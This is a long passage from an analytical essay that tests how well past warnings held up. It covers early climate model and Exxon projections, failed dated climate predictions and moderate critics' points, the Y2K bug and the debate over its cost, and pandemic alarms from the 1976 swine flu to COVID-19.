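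Several projections from the 1970s did well partly by luck. Their models were too sensitive because they assumed that the air warms at once, though the oceans absorb heat and delay the warming. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, and the two errors roughly canceled. This weakens the statement by Hausfather's team in RealClimate (2019) that current models are probably right "for mostly the right reasons", but the problem affects only the oldest models, since later ones included the oceans and their projections still held up.

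### What Exxon's scientists projected

Oil company scientists had no obvious need to believe that their employer's product would cause a catastrophe, so their projections are a useful check on the idea that belief in warming is an environmentalist's faith. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal company documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. They found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003 and applied the same two tests to them. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models for 12 of these and taken the other four from outside research.

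On temperature alone, 10 of the 16 projections matched later observations, and 12 did after the correction for forcing. Some of Exxon's graphs show several emission scenarios, and if each graph counts only once, 10 of 12 matched on temperature. Newspapers reported the resulting range of 63 to 83 per cent. Exxon's projections averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade, and those of university and government scientists averaged 0.19 °C. In its documents, Exxon also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the research for governments, announced that a human influence was detectable.

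In public, though, Exxon's executives questioned climate models. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said in 1999 that projections came from "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models weren't good enough, although Exxon's own 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3 °C.

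Two of the three researchers have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to check their reading of the executives' statements. Their assessment of the projections is much harder to slant, because anyone can compare the company's old graphs with the temperature record.

### The first month above 2 °C

November 2026 was 2.05 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, according to *The first month above 2C* (Hausfather, 2026). It was the first month above 2 °C in ERA5, a dataset that starts in 1940, and it beat the previous record by 0.27 °C. *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels* (Baddour, 2026) reports that the month also included the first full week above 2 °C. Other datasets can differ from ERA5 by as much as 0.1 °C, so some may put the month slightly below 2 °C.

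A single month is weak evidence about the projections, though. About 0.6 °C of November's warmth was above the long-term trend, and Hausfather attributes most of the excess to an El Niño that looks likely to be the strongest on record. (El Niño is a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide for about a year.) The Paris Agreement's limits refer to long-term average warming, which is now 1.4 to 1.5 °C. The trend is better evidence. It has been 0.28 °C per decade over the past 30 years, compared with about 0.2 °C in the older projections. The comparison is imperfect, because most of those projections cover earlier decades and a strong El Niño at the end of a series steepens the trend a little. Still, it is no longer defensible to say that the models exaggerated the warming in general.

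Critics made the opposite mistake after the strong El Niño of 1998. In 2006 the geologist Bob Carter wrote in the Telegraph that global warming had stopped in 1998. Two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, bet the climate scientist James Annan $10,000 that 2012–2017 would be cooler than 1998–2003, and lost by a wide margin.

### Did scientists predict an ice age in the 1970s?

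In a 1997 speech, Raymond said that some of "today's prophets of doom from global warming" had predicted in the 1970s that a new ice age was coming. This claim has since been a standard reply to climate warnings, usually in the stronger form that scientists in general expected cooling.

In the 1970s a few scientists warned of global cooling. The Northern Hemisphere had cooled slightly since the 1940s, and researchers knew that particles from smokestacks reflect sunlight. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated in Science that a fourfold increase in such particles could lower the world's temperature by 3.5 °C, perhaps enough to start an ice age. In April 1975 Newsweek ran an article called "The Cooling World", which critics of climate warnings still share.

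But most papers on the question expected warming. Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck surveyed papers published between 1965 and 1979 and found 7 that expected cooling, 44 that expected warming and 20 that took no side. According to Supran and colleagues, about 14 per cent of the surveyed papers published up to 1977 expected cooling. In 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, showed the company's management committee a graph projecting that carbon dioxide would overwhelm any natural cooling and make the earth hotter than it had been in at least 150,000 years.

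Raymond's remark is accurate about Schneider, who later became a prominent voice on warming, worked on nuclear winter, and joined Ehrlich's second bet against Simon. But Schneider changed his mind within a few years because he found that his paper had overestimated the effect of the particles and underestimated that of carbon dioxide. The switch alone proves little, since a person who needed a catastrophe to believe in could also have switched from cooling to warming, but Schneider published the errors that led to it. Governments then cut smokestack pollution, so the fourfold increase never happened.

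The 1971 paper is also one of the 17 projections that Hausfather and colleagues tested, because it included a forecast for carbon dioxide. It had the lowest skill score on temperature, 0.19, because it projected far too little warming.

### The Arctic without summer ice

Scientists call the Arctic Ocean ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometers of ice remain in September, at the end of the summer melt. The best-known prediction of an early ice-free summer came from Wieslaw Maslowski of the Naval Postgraduate School in California. At a San Francisco conference in December 2007, he said his team's model pointed to an ice-free summer by 2013, and that even this date might be too conservative.

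Al Gore made the claim famous at the Copenhagen climate summit two years later. He said Maslowski had estimated a 75 per cent chance that the ice would vanish for part of the summer within five to seven years. Maslowski told The Times that he didn't know where the figure came from and would never estimate the odds so exactly. Gore's office said Maslowski had mentioned it in conversation years before. In 2012 the Cambridge oceanographer Peter Wadhams predicted that the final collapse would come in 2015 or 2016.

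All of these dates passed with millions of square kilometers of ice left. The September minimum fell to about 3.4 million in 2012, and no year through 2025 went lower. In 2025 it was about 4.6 million.

The claim had some support in the scientific literature. In a 2012 review article, Maslowski and colleagues extended the recent decline in ice volume in a straight line and reached zero around 2016, give or take three years. But most models projected a date decades later, and the IPCC's 2007 report projected that late-summer ice would survive until the latter part of the century. A straight line also leaves out a physical process that slows the loss. Thin ice lets heat out of the ocean faster than thick ice, so it grows back quickly in the winter after a summer of heavy melting.

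Mainstream models had also been wrong, but they had underestimated the loss of ice. Julienne Stroeve and colleagues showed in 2007 that September Arctic sea ice had been shrinking by 7.8 per cent a decade since 1953, about three times the average in the models. The IPCC now thinks the Arctic will probably have at least one ice-free September before 2050. Critics were right to reject the 2013 date, but wrong if they concluded that the ice was safe.

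### Five years, twelve years and six billion deaths

James Anderson, whose instruments had helped settle the cause of the ozone hole, told an audience in Chicago in January 2018 that there was essentially no chance of any permanent Arctic ice surviving past 2022. He called for a transformation of industry on a wartime scale within five years. A website called Grit Post reported this under a headline saying that humans would go extinct unless they fixed climate change by 2023. Greta Thunberg shared the article that June, paraphrasing it as a warning that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. She later deleted the post. Anderson was wrong about the ice, but Grit Post added the claim about extinction. Critics who mocked Thunberg for predicting the end of the world by 2023 also misread the claim, because five years was the deadline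 for action.

In October 2018 the IPCC reported that keeping warming to 1.5 °C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions to about 45 per cent below their 2010 level by 2030. Newspapers reported this as a twelve-year deadline to prevent a catastrophe. In January 2019 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people feared the world would end in twelve years if nobody addressed climate change, though she later said only a fool would take that literally. Myles Allen, a leading contributor to the IPCC report, asked campaigners to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030. The harm increases with every fraction of a degree. Governments chose 1.5 °C as a target, and there is no known threshold just above it where the harm rises abruptly.

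Critics also confuse deadlines for action with dates of predicted harm. Noel Brown, a United Nations official, told the Associated Press in 1989 that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if governments did not reverse the warming by 2000. Lists of failed predictions often include his warning as a forecast that the nations would be under water by 2000.

Roger Hallam, a founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC in August 2019 that science predicted the death of six billion people this century. No body of research projected that many deaths. The number seems to come from a Guardian article published that May, which quoted Johan Rockström, the director of a leading German climate institute, as doubting that a world 4 °C warmer could support even a billion people. The newspaper later corrected the quotation, because Rockström had said eight billion. He had added "or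 maybe even half of that", which is still alarming, but he was speaking to a journalist about a level of warming that the world may never reach.

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck have collected dozens of such predictions with specific dates. The ones above reached the public through campaigners, politicians and headlines, but some came from working scientists, namely Maslowski, Wadhams and Anderson. These were individual judgments that most of the field did not share.

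### Where the moderate critics have a point

The most useful critics of climate warnings accept the warming and question how much damage it will do. They have three good arguments.

Weather disasters kill far fewer people than they used to. The World Meteorological Organization counted about 170 deaths a day from storms, floods, droughts and extreme temperatures in the 1970s and 1980s, and about 40 a day in the 2010s. The number of recorded disasters rose several times over, though much of that rise came from better reporting. Bjørn Lomborg, whom Crichton defended, has emphasized the fall in deaths for years, and he is right that forecasts, shelters and higher incomes have so far outweighed any effect of warming on the death toll.

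The disaster figures miss most deaths from heat, which doctors usually record as heart or lung failure. One study attributed about 60,000 European deaths to heat in the summer of 2022. Cold still kills several times as many people worldwide as heat, so moderate warming also saves some lives. But the IPCC estimates that heatwaves that used to come once a decade now come nearly three times as often.

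Critics were also right about the highest emission scenario, RCP8.5, which leads to more than 4 °C of warming by 2100. Thousands of studies used it, and many described it as "business as usual". It assumed that the world would burn several times as much coal as it does today. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned that assumption in 2017, and the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. campaigned against the scenario's misuse. In 2020 Hausfather himself and Glen Peters wrote in Nature that calling it business as usual was misleading. The scientists who design scenarios for the next generation of climate models have since dropped emissions that high as implausible. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming.

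Part of this improvement is harm averted by heeding the warnings. Some governments subsidized solar panels and wind turbines when they were expensive, and larger production made them cheap. But the coal assumption was doubtful from the start, so climate policy doesn't account for the whole difference. Hausfather and colleagues found that most of the early projections had also overestimated future carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million.

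Economists disagree widely about the cost of warming. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for this work, estimated that 3 °C of warming would cost about 2 per cent of world income. In 2024 Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated that one more degree would cost more than 10 per cent. Another 2024 paper, in Nature, estimated that the world was already committed to losing 19 per cent of its income by the middle of the century. The journal retracted it in December 2025, after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the result. The corrected estimate was 17 per cent, but with much wider uncertainty. These estimates depend heavily on whether a hot year lowers output once or slows growth permanently, and economists can't yet tell which from the data.

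Low estimates of economic damage leave out much of the harm, because a coral reef or a flooded village contributes little to world income. Heat stress bleached more than four-fifths of the world's reef area in just over two years, according to a survey that ended in 2025. Sea level is rising about as fast as scientists said it would. In 1996 the IPCC projected a rise of about 8 centimeters over the next 30 years, and the actual rise was about 9.

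The scores below judge the dismissals, with the warming, its impacts and the collapse of civilization in separate columns.

| Claim | Warming | Impacts | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Greenhouse gases heat the planet. Dismissal wrong | Warming worsens heatwaves, raises the sea and kills reefs. Dismissal wrong | Climate damage brings down societies worldwide. Undecided |
| Size | About 0.2 °C per decade. Dismissal wrong | More people die in disasters, and incomes suffer badly. Dismissal partly right | Billions of people die. Undecided |
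| Timing | Detectable by about 2000. Dismissal wrong | Already under way. Dismissal wrong | Within a few years of the warning. Dismissal right |
| Without action | Warming continues while emissions do. Dismissal wrong | Damage grows with the warming. Dismissal wrong | Collapse becomes unavoidable. Undecided |

The "partly right" rating is for the death toll from disasters, since the effect on incomes is still in dispute. Most of the collapse column is undecided because most of the century is still ahead and few researchers have studied the question. Luke Kemp and colleagues complained about the lack of research in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2022. They called for studies of whether climate change could lead to worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction, but did not predict either outcome.

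## Did Y2K prove the sceptics right?

Y2K proved the sceptics partly right. Society did not collapse on 1 January 2000, and many organizations that had barely prepared came through without serious trouble, so some of the money spent on preparing was probably wasted. But the software fault was real, and large institutions could not safely have left their old programs unrepaired. The warning came with an exact date, but it is still hard to judge because most owners of dangerous systems had repaired them by then.

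### The missing century

Programmers in the 1960s stored 1968 as 68, because memory cost about a dollar per character and a punch card had only 80 columns. They assumed their programs would be out of use long before 2000. Many weren't, and newer programs copied the two-digit format to exchange data with the old ones.

Programs measure time by subtracting one date from another. A loan that runs from July 1998 to July 2005 lasts seven years, but with two-digit years the sum is

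05 − 98 = −93

Programs that stored years as two digits made any period crossing the end of the century 100 years too low, so seven years became −93. Some programs dropped the minus sign and got 93 years. At 5 per cent simple interest, a borrower would then owe $4,650 in interest on a $1,000 loan instead of $350. In January 2000, according to WORLD's *Feeling a little let down*, a video store in Albany, New York, billed a customer $91,250 for a late tape, which works out to $2.50 a day for 100 years.

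The Y2K problem was easy to understand, and a single date was easy to correct. A programmer could add the missing digits, or tell the program to read 00 to 50 as years in the 2000s and 51 to 99 as years in the 1900s. The expensive part was finding the dates. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), a report by a special committee of the US Senate, cited an estimate of 36 million programs, in more than 500 programming languages. A single bank could have over 50,000 programs, and changing the dates in one often meant changing every program that exchanged data with it. People also worried about the tens of billions of microchips inside machines, because at first nobody knew which of them used dates.

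Some employers were warned early enough to avoid the problem cheaply. In *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson recalls working in 1986 for a bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit years. His boss warned that the software would start to fail in 1999, first on 180-day deposits and then on 90-day ones. The bank's leaders replied that the board had approved the plan and they would tolerate no opposition. His boss resigned, and the bank later spent a fortune fixing the problem.

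### Programmers and preachers

Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer, made the Y2K problem widely known in 1993 with an article in Computerworld magazine. He predicted that it would cost billions of dollars, and says he mainly wanted people to test their own systems. He became less worried as the repairs progressed. In an oral history from Columbia Engineering, he recalls that a newspaper asked to photograph his survival supplies in mid-1999, and he said he had none. He spent New Year's Eve on a flight from Chicago to London.

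Official forecasts were also fairly calm by then. According to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the Senate committee reported in March 1999 that it expected no more than "a bump in the road" in the United States. In November, John Koskinen, who ran the White House effort, told Congress that the power, telephone, financial and main transport networks would keep working.

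Other experts were much gloomier. The economist Edward Yardeni put the risk of a global recession at 40 per cent in a 1998 television interview, which Retro Report's *From Y2K to 2038* replays. Ed Yourdon, a prominent software expert, co-wrote the bestseller *Time Bomb 2000*. Koskinen said in a January 2000 interview, *What Happened to Y2K?*, that many of the doomsayers were programmers, and that he disagreed with them about whether anyone could finish the repairs in time. Their pessimism had some basis, since large software projects usually run late.

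Gary North, the loudest prophet of collapse, had a doctorate in history and admitted that he lacked technical training, as Christianity Today noted. He was a Christian Reconstructionist who wanted to rebuild society under Old Testament law. Christian Research Institute's *High-Tech Apocalypse?* points out that North expected a vast social upheaval but did not believe he was living in the end times. In April 1999 he predicted widespread shortages of medicine and wrote that "it's impossible for everyone to get through Y2K alive", according to Religion Watch (1999). The television evangelist Jerry Falwell, who did expect Christ's return, thought Y2K might be God's way of humbling America.

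The comparison with end-of-the-world religion was accurate for some of the people who warned about Y2K, but they were a minority even among conservative Christians. Tapia (2002), in *Techno-Armageddon*, describes the believers she studied as a small subculture. Cowan (2003), in *Confronting the Failed Failure*, found two main responses among evangelicals, one of which was to prepare for the bug while denying that it fulfilled any prophecy.

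After the date passed, some of the preachers kept warning of trouble, like Crichton's man with the placard. On 3 January North said that supply chains "remain an issue". Michael Hyatt, a Christian publisher who had written three books on the coming chaos, told his followers that things were "far from over". But Jerry Jenkins, co-author of the *Left Behind* novels, said he regretted having talked about Y2K at all.

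### How the two warnings merged

North had predicted an apocalypse and de Jager had not, but their warnings were easy to treat as one episode of millennial hysteria because they shared language and an audience. Computerworld had titled de Jager's article "Doomsday 2000", and Christianity Today interviewed a believer who had been convinced by both de Jager's articles and North's website that nobody would solve the problem. The astronomer Clifford Stoll, a prominent critic, still says it was obvious for years "that no such apocalypse would happen", which is a good answer to North but not to de Jager. De Jager complains that people judge Y2K by "the Rapture that didn't happen" and ignore the repairs.

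Before 2000, however, the preachers may have made the engineers look more reasonable. The economist John Quiggin, one of the few public skeptics at the time, argues in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) that people who wanted to repair everything could present themselves as the sensible center, with North at one extreme and doubters like Quiggin at the other. In a later blog post, *An echo of Y2K* (Quiggin, 2009), he says that climate skeptics mostly went along with the Y2K effort until the date had passed, then began citing it as a false alarm. Much of the ridicule therefore came after the outcome was known.

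### What broke and what it cost

Failures began years before 2000, as programs started handling dates from 2000 onwards. In a group of 128 large American companies, 7 per cent had run into the problem by December 1997 and 37 per cent by March 1998. Most companies fixed these errors before the public noticed.

The Senate committee listed failures from around the world in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), though it could not verify every case or confirm that the date had caused it:

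- A US military satellite intelligence system failed at its ground station shortly after midnight Greenwich time.
- About $50 million in Medicare payments went out a day late.
- In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down.
- Courthouse systems failed in Naples and Venice, and a court in Bari accidentally erased its data for 1999.
- Hospitals in Egypt and Sweden had trouble with dialysis machines.
- A boiler pump failed in the far east of Russia, and 8,900 people lost their heating.

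Perhaps the most harmful error was discovered too late to be included in the list. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women until staff caught the mistake in May 2000. By then 154 women had received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. The hospital had told four of them that their risk was low when they were carrying a baby with the condition.

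The list is certainly incomplete, because companies and governments had no reason to advertise their mistakes. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, officially reported no incidents, even though reliable news services had reported many there. Still, no country could have hidden a failure that cut off its electricity or closed its banks for a week.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. Before the date, the consulting firm Gartner forecast $600 billion worldwide, and the software researcher Capers Jones forecast more than $1.6 trillion, including over $300 billion for lawsuits and damages. Later estimates were mostly lower:

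| Source of estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, extended to the world by Koskinen | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion | none given |
| A Newsweek journalist | none given | $500 billion |

The totals differ partly because organizations had no common way of counting. Many assumed a dollar per line of code. Koskinen's world total rests on his guess that the United States accounted for about half of the spending. Companies spent much of the money on new computers they would have bought within two or three years anyway, so the extra cost of Y2K was smaller than these totals.

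### The places that did little

If repairs averted a disaster, people who made few repairs should have suffered one. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country worked only on its critical systems. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. *Countdown to Year 2000 What You See Is What You Get* (Reid, 1999) cites a survey in which more than 40 per cent of 14 million small American businesses planned to do nothing. Yet Italy had no serious disruption, and Quiggin says that unprepared small businesses and schools had few or no problems when they reopened in January.

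Ross Anderson had predicted much of what happened. In July 1998 he put the chance of serious disruption across Britain at about 5 per cent, and the chance of no measurable economic damage at 20 per cent. Cambridge University then surveyed its hundred or so departments and institutes, including medical departments and laboratories with particle accelerators, and its thirty colleges, which functioned much like hotels. Most systems were fine. Many of the faulty ones only needed the date reset, and others would print a wrong date that nobody relied on. Some machines had to be replaced, but staff could have worked around every one of those failures, for example by replacing a failed electronic door lock with an ordinary one in half an hour.

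On 11 December 1999, Anderson concluded that none of the bugs found so far would have seriously harmed the university if everyone had ignored them until January. He also thought that a small business owner who was doing nothing about Y2K was probably acting rationally. His assessment is better evidence than most later judgments because he published it before the outcome was known. In 1996 he had bought a secluded house with a well, partly because he was worried about Y2K, so he had not set out to prove that the danger was imaginary.

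### Quiggin's case against the spending

Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted, and that most organizations should have waited for programs to break and then repaired them, an approach called "fix on failure". He makes an exception for critical systems that must run continuously, such as aircraft navigation.

Quiggin argues that organizations were already used to unreliable software and had backups and manual procedures. Leap years had caused date errors for decades without causing disasters. He also argues that the failures should have been spread out, because financial programs handle future dates and many organizations began their 2000 fiscal year during 1999. Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of all failures would occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. No critical system failures were reported in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

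That last inference is slightly too strong, since a year without failures can also be luck. Even if failures averaged one or two a year, there would often be none. But a year without failures was good evidence against mass failure, and it was available in time to act on. Australia's Treasury was also calm. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, it thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence among businesses and consumers.

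Quiggin blames the overspending on lopsided incentives. Managers who skipped the repairs and whose systems then failed could expect blame and, especially in the United States, lawsuits, while those who spent too much could say that the repairs had worked. Koskinen described the same incentive when he defended the spending. He said managers could not excuse a major failure in January 2000 by pointing to the money they had saved.

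### Borrowed repairs

Defenders of the spending reply that the latecomers benefited from other people's work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under United Nations auspices, reported that repairing business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996. Experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998, but automated tools cut it to a few cents. Early testers also showed which equipment was safe. Koskinen's favorite example was elevators. Clearing them took about a year of testing, and after that nobody else had to worry about them. Software makers sent out corrected versions, so a customer who had never heard of the bug might still have received the fix.

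The Senate committee added that many countries had done more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realized, and that some had simply set their computers' clocks back. It also suggested that the less prepared countries relied less on computers. Quiggin rightly calls that explanation absurd for Italy, which had plenty of computers.

He has two answers to the argument that late starters could copy other people's repairs. First, officials had said that organizations must check huge numbers of individual devices, which is hard to reconcile with copying. Second, he asks why Australia didn't copy repairs too if this worked so well for Italy.

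The second answer is strong for schools and small firms. Software makers' patches may explain why a school's computers kept working, but they don't justify paying someone to check its microwave ovens. The answer is weaker for the early starters as a group, because somebody had to write the patches and test the elevators. It is weakest for large institutions that wrote their own programs. No outside company could send a patch for code that a bank had written and altered for thirty years, so banks in countries that started late still had to repair theirs. Italy had few problems in January 2000, but that doesn't show that a bank could have done nothing.

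Los Angeles County checked thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60 per cent would have stopped without repairs. The figure comes from Koskinen, who had reason to defend the program, but it is at least based on an inspection. The Cambridge survey also supports the defenders on one point, because manufacturers had supplied patches for all the university's major equipment that needed them. Fixing systems only after they fail also depends on somebody noticing the failure, and the computer in Sheffield gave plausible wrong answers for months.

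Some defenders overstate their case as well. In *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column in Communications of the ACM, Robert Glass suspected that 99 per cent of the money for fixing Y2K was well spent. He offered no figures, and the Cambridge survey makes his estimate hard to believe.

### The records that would settle it

Quiggin and the defenders make different predictions about systems that nobody had repaired or patched. If he is right, most of these kept working or were running again within hours. If the defenders are right, unprepared organizations did well mainly where a patch had reached them, and the rest had serious trouble. The useful evidence would be:

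- tests of unrepaired programs with the clock set forward, separating those that stopped or miscalculated from those that merely printed a wrong date
- records of which unprepared organizations had received patches before January 2000
- logs of how long each failure lasted and what harm it did
- comparisons of similar organizations that spent very different amounts, such as two English water companies Anderson mentions, one of which was spending about a hundredth of the other's £30 million

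Many organizations had some of this information but kept it private, often for fear of lawsuits. Governments showed little interest in collecting it afterward, and most of the records are probably gone by now. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on Y2K, but its 17-page official review did not compare costs and benefits. Quiggin's *Y2K*, a retrospective 25 years after the event, found that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

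The table scores the dismissal of each warning.

| Claim | The engineers' warning | Social collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Two-digit years make programs stop or miscalculate. Dismissal wrong | Failures spread through power, telephones and banking until society breaks down. Dismissal right |
| Size | Organizations of every size, and the chips inside machines, are in serious danger. Dismissal partly right | Many people die, and modern life ends. Dismissal right |
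| Timing | Errors start before 2000 and peak around the new year. Dismissal wrong | January 2000. Dismissal right |
| Without action | Large financial, payroll and benefit systems fail. Dismissal wrong | Collapse comes because nobody can finish the repairs. Dismissal right |

The critics were partly right about the size of the problem, mainly because of small organizations and microchips. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent, so the earlier forecast was at least 2,000 times too high. The judgement about what would have happened to large systems without repairs is an inference from how the programs worked and from tests, since nobody left a major bank unrepaired for comparison. Ignoring North, however, meant continuing repairs that were already well under way, and those repairs were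 enough to prevent the collapse he predicted.

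## Were the pandemic warnings sound?

Public health experts were right that a severe pandemic would come, but mostly wrong about which virus would cause it and when. Unlike Y2K, pandemics recur, so experts have given much the same warning several times. No pandemic followed the alarms of 1976 and 2005, a mild one followed the alarm of 2009, and COVID-19 killed about 15 million people in 2020 and 2021.

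### The soldiers at Fort Dix

In January 1976 thousands of recruits arrived at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and many fell ill. Most had an ordinary strain of flu. One recruit refused to go to the hospital, joined an overnight hike, and died on 4 February. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in samples from him and four other soldiers. The virus was similar to the one that had killed about half a million Americans in 1918.

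*Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that 13 soldiers died or were hospitalized with the new virus, and estimates from blood tests that about 230 recruits caught it. None of the nine patients whom investigators interviewed had been near pigs, so the virus was passing from person to person, which made a pandemic possible.

The timing also seemed to fit a pattern. On 13 February, as the CDC was confirming its result, the New York Times published an article by the virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who noted that pandemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968. A simple reading, he wrote, "tells us that 11 plus 1968 is 1979". *The Swine Flu Affair*, the official 1978 review by Neustadt and Fineberg, quotes the article as an example of what experts then believed. Another theory held that a few flu viruses circulate in rotation. Antibodies in old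 people's blood suggested that the 1957 virus had circulated in 1890 and the 1968 virus in 1900, so the swine virus of 1918 would be next.

Both theories turned out to be wrong. Dowdle (2006), in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, explains that the epidemic of the late 1940s was not a true pandemic. An existing virus had mutated in the usual way, and a faulty classification had listed it as a new type. Without that epidemic, the gaps between pandemics from 1890 to 1968 are 28, 39 and 11 years, which is not a cycle. Later analysis also linked the 1968 virus to 1890 instead of 1900, which broke the proposed recycling sequence. Dowdle ran the CDC laboratory that identified the Fort Dix virus.

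### Vaccinating a whole country

Salon's *The last great swine flu epidemic* (2009) quotes the health secretary, David Mathews, as saying in early 1976 that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans". That figure appears to be the 1918 toll doubled because the population had doubled. The CDC's vaccine advisers did not think the virus was that dangerous. The agency compared it with the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, which killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans.

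The CDC proposed vaccinating everyone. In a memo quoted in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), it argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford announced the plan on 24 March. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until swine flu appeared somewhere else. The CDC's leaders thought that would be too slow, because in 1957 the flu had arrived before clinics could give most of their doses.

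By the time vaccination began on 1 October, there was good evidence that the danger was small. The virus had disappeared from Fort Dix in February, and nobody had isolated it outside the base. British researchers had given it to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms. In the spring a panel of 15 experts had put the chance of further outbreaks at 10 per cent, and thought an epidemic would be more like the pandemics of 1957 or 1968 than that of 1918. But the quiet summer wasn't conclusive, because the 1918 flu had also died down after its first outbreaks in spring.

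A 10 per cent chance of a pandemic on the scale of 1957 or 1968 means an expected 3,300 to 7,000 deaths. This somewhat overstates the danger, because a further outbreak might not have become a pandemic, but the risk still justified making the vaccine. Injecting tens of millions of people before anyone found a second outbreak is much harder to defend.

Clinics vaccinated more than 40 million people in ten weeks. By mid-December the CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, and six of the patients had died. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* counts swine flu among only four confirmed false positives. It reports that the disease struck one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government stopped the program on 16 December and eventually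 paid $83 million in compensation. The recruit was the only person known to have died from the virus at Fort Dix.

Neustadt and Fineberg blamed, among other things, "overconfidence by specialists in theories spun from meagre evidence". Sencer, who directed the CDC at the time, still thought it was better to overreact than underreact when lives were at stake. Kilbourne (2006), in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, likewise defended his support for immediate vaccination as based on the science then available. These defenses of the decision don't make the forecast any better.

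The early critics dismissed the plan on ordinary grounds. Ralph Nader's Health Research Group called it alarmist and hinted at a plot to waste public money, and two congressmen suspected a windfall for vaccine makers. A health official from New Jersey, where the outbreak had occurred, also opposed the plan.

### Bird flu, then swine flu again

H5N1, a bird flu, killed six people in Hong Kong in 1997 and reappeared in 2003. By the end of 2005 it had killed about half of the roughly 140 people known to have caught it, nearly all of them from poultry. That September David Nabarro, the United Nations' new flu coordinator, said a pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. The World Health Organization (WHO) quickly gave 2 million to 7.4 million as a better estimate. The American government's plan allowed for up to 1.9 million deaths in the United States.

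The warnings forecast what would happen if the virus became able to spread easily between people. Critics mostly attacked the claim that this was imminent. In the Weekly Standard, the journalist Michael Fumento pointed out that H5N1 had been infecting poultry since 1959 without causing a pandemic. This was a reasonable objection to the timing, although a virus can acquire new mutations at any point.

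The next pandemic began in the spring of 2009 with a new strain of H1N1 that came from pigs. The anthropologist Caduff reports in *What Went Wrong* (2020) that estimates of its fatality rate in the first ten weeks ranged from 0.1 to 5.1 per cent, but the WHO later put it at 0.02 per cent. Early estimates are often too high because doctors see the sickest patients first, and nobody counts the people who recover at home.

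| Alarm | Deaths forecast | Deaths that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | 1 million in the United States | 1 |
| H5N1, 2005 | 2 to 7.4 million worldwide (WHO), or up to 150 million (Nabarro) | About 475 confirmed by August 2025 |
| H1N1, 2009 | Up to 65,000 in Britain, 30,000 to 90,000 in the United States | 457 in Britain, about 12,500 in the United States |
| COVID-19, March 2020 | 510,000 in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, if nobody acted | About 230,000 and 1.2 million, with action |

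The British figure for 2009 was a worst case for planners, and the American one was a "plausible scenario", so neither was a prediction of the most likely outcome. But newspapers reported them prominently, and both were far too high.

In January 2010 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German physician who chaired the Council of Europe's health committee, accused drug companies of pushing the WHO into declaring a "false pandemic". Critics had noticed that the WHO removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website about a month before it declared the pandemic. The BMJ then reported that some experts who had written the WHO's earlier flu guidance had taken money from companies that made flu drugs.

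Some of this criticism was fair. An independent review chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had also studied the 1976 affair, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decision, but it criticized the WHO for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret and for failing to convey how severe the disease was. The 2009 outbreak was a pandemic by the usual definition. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* explains that the term depends on how far a new virus spreads, not how deadly it is.

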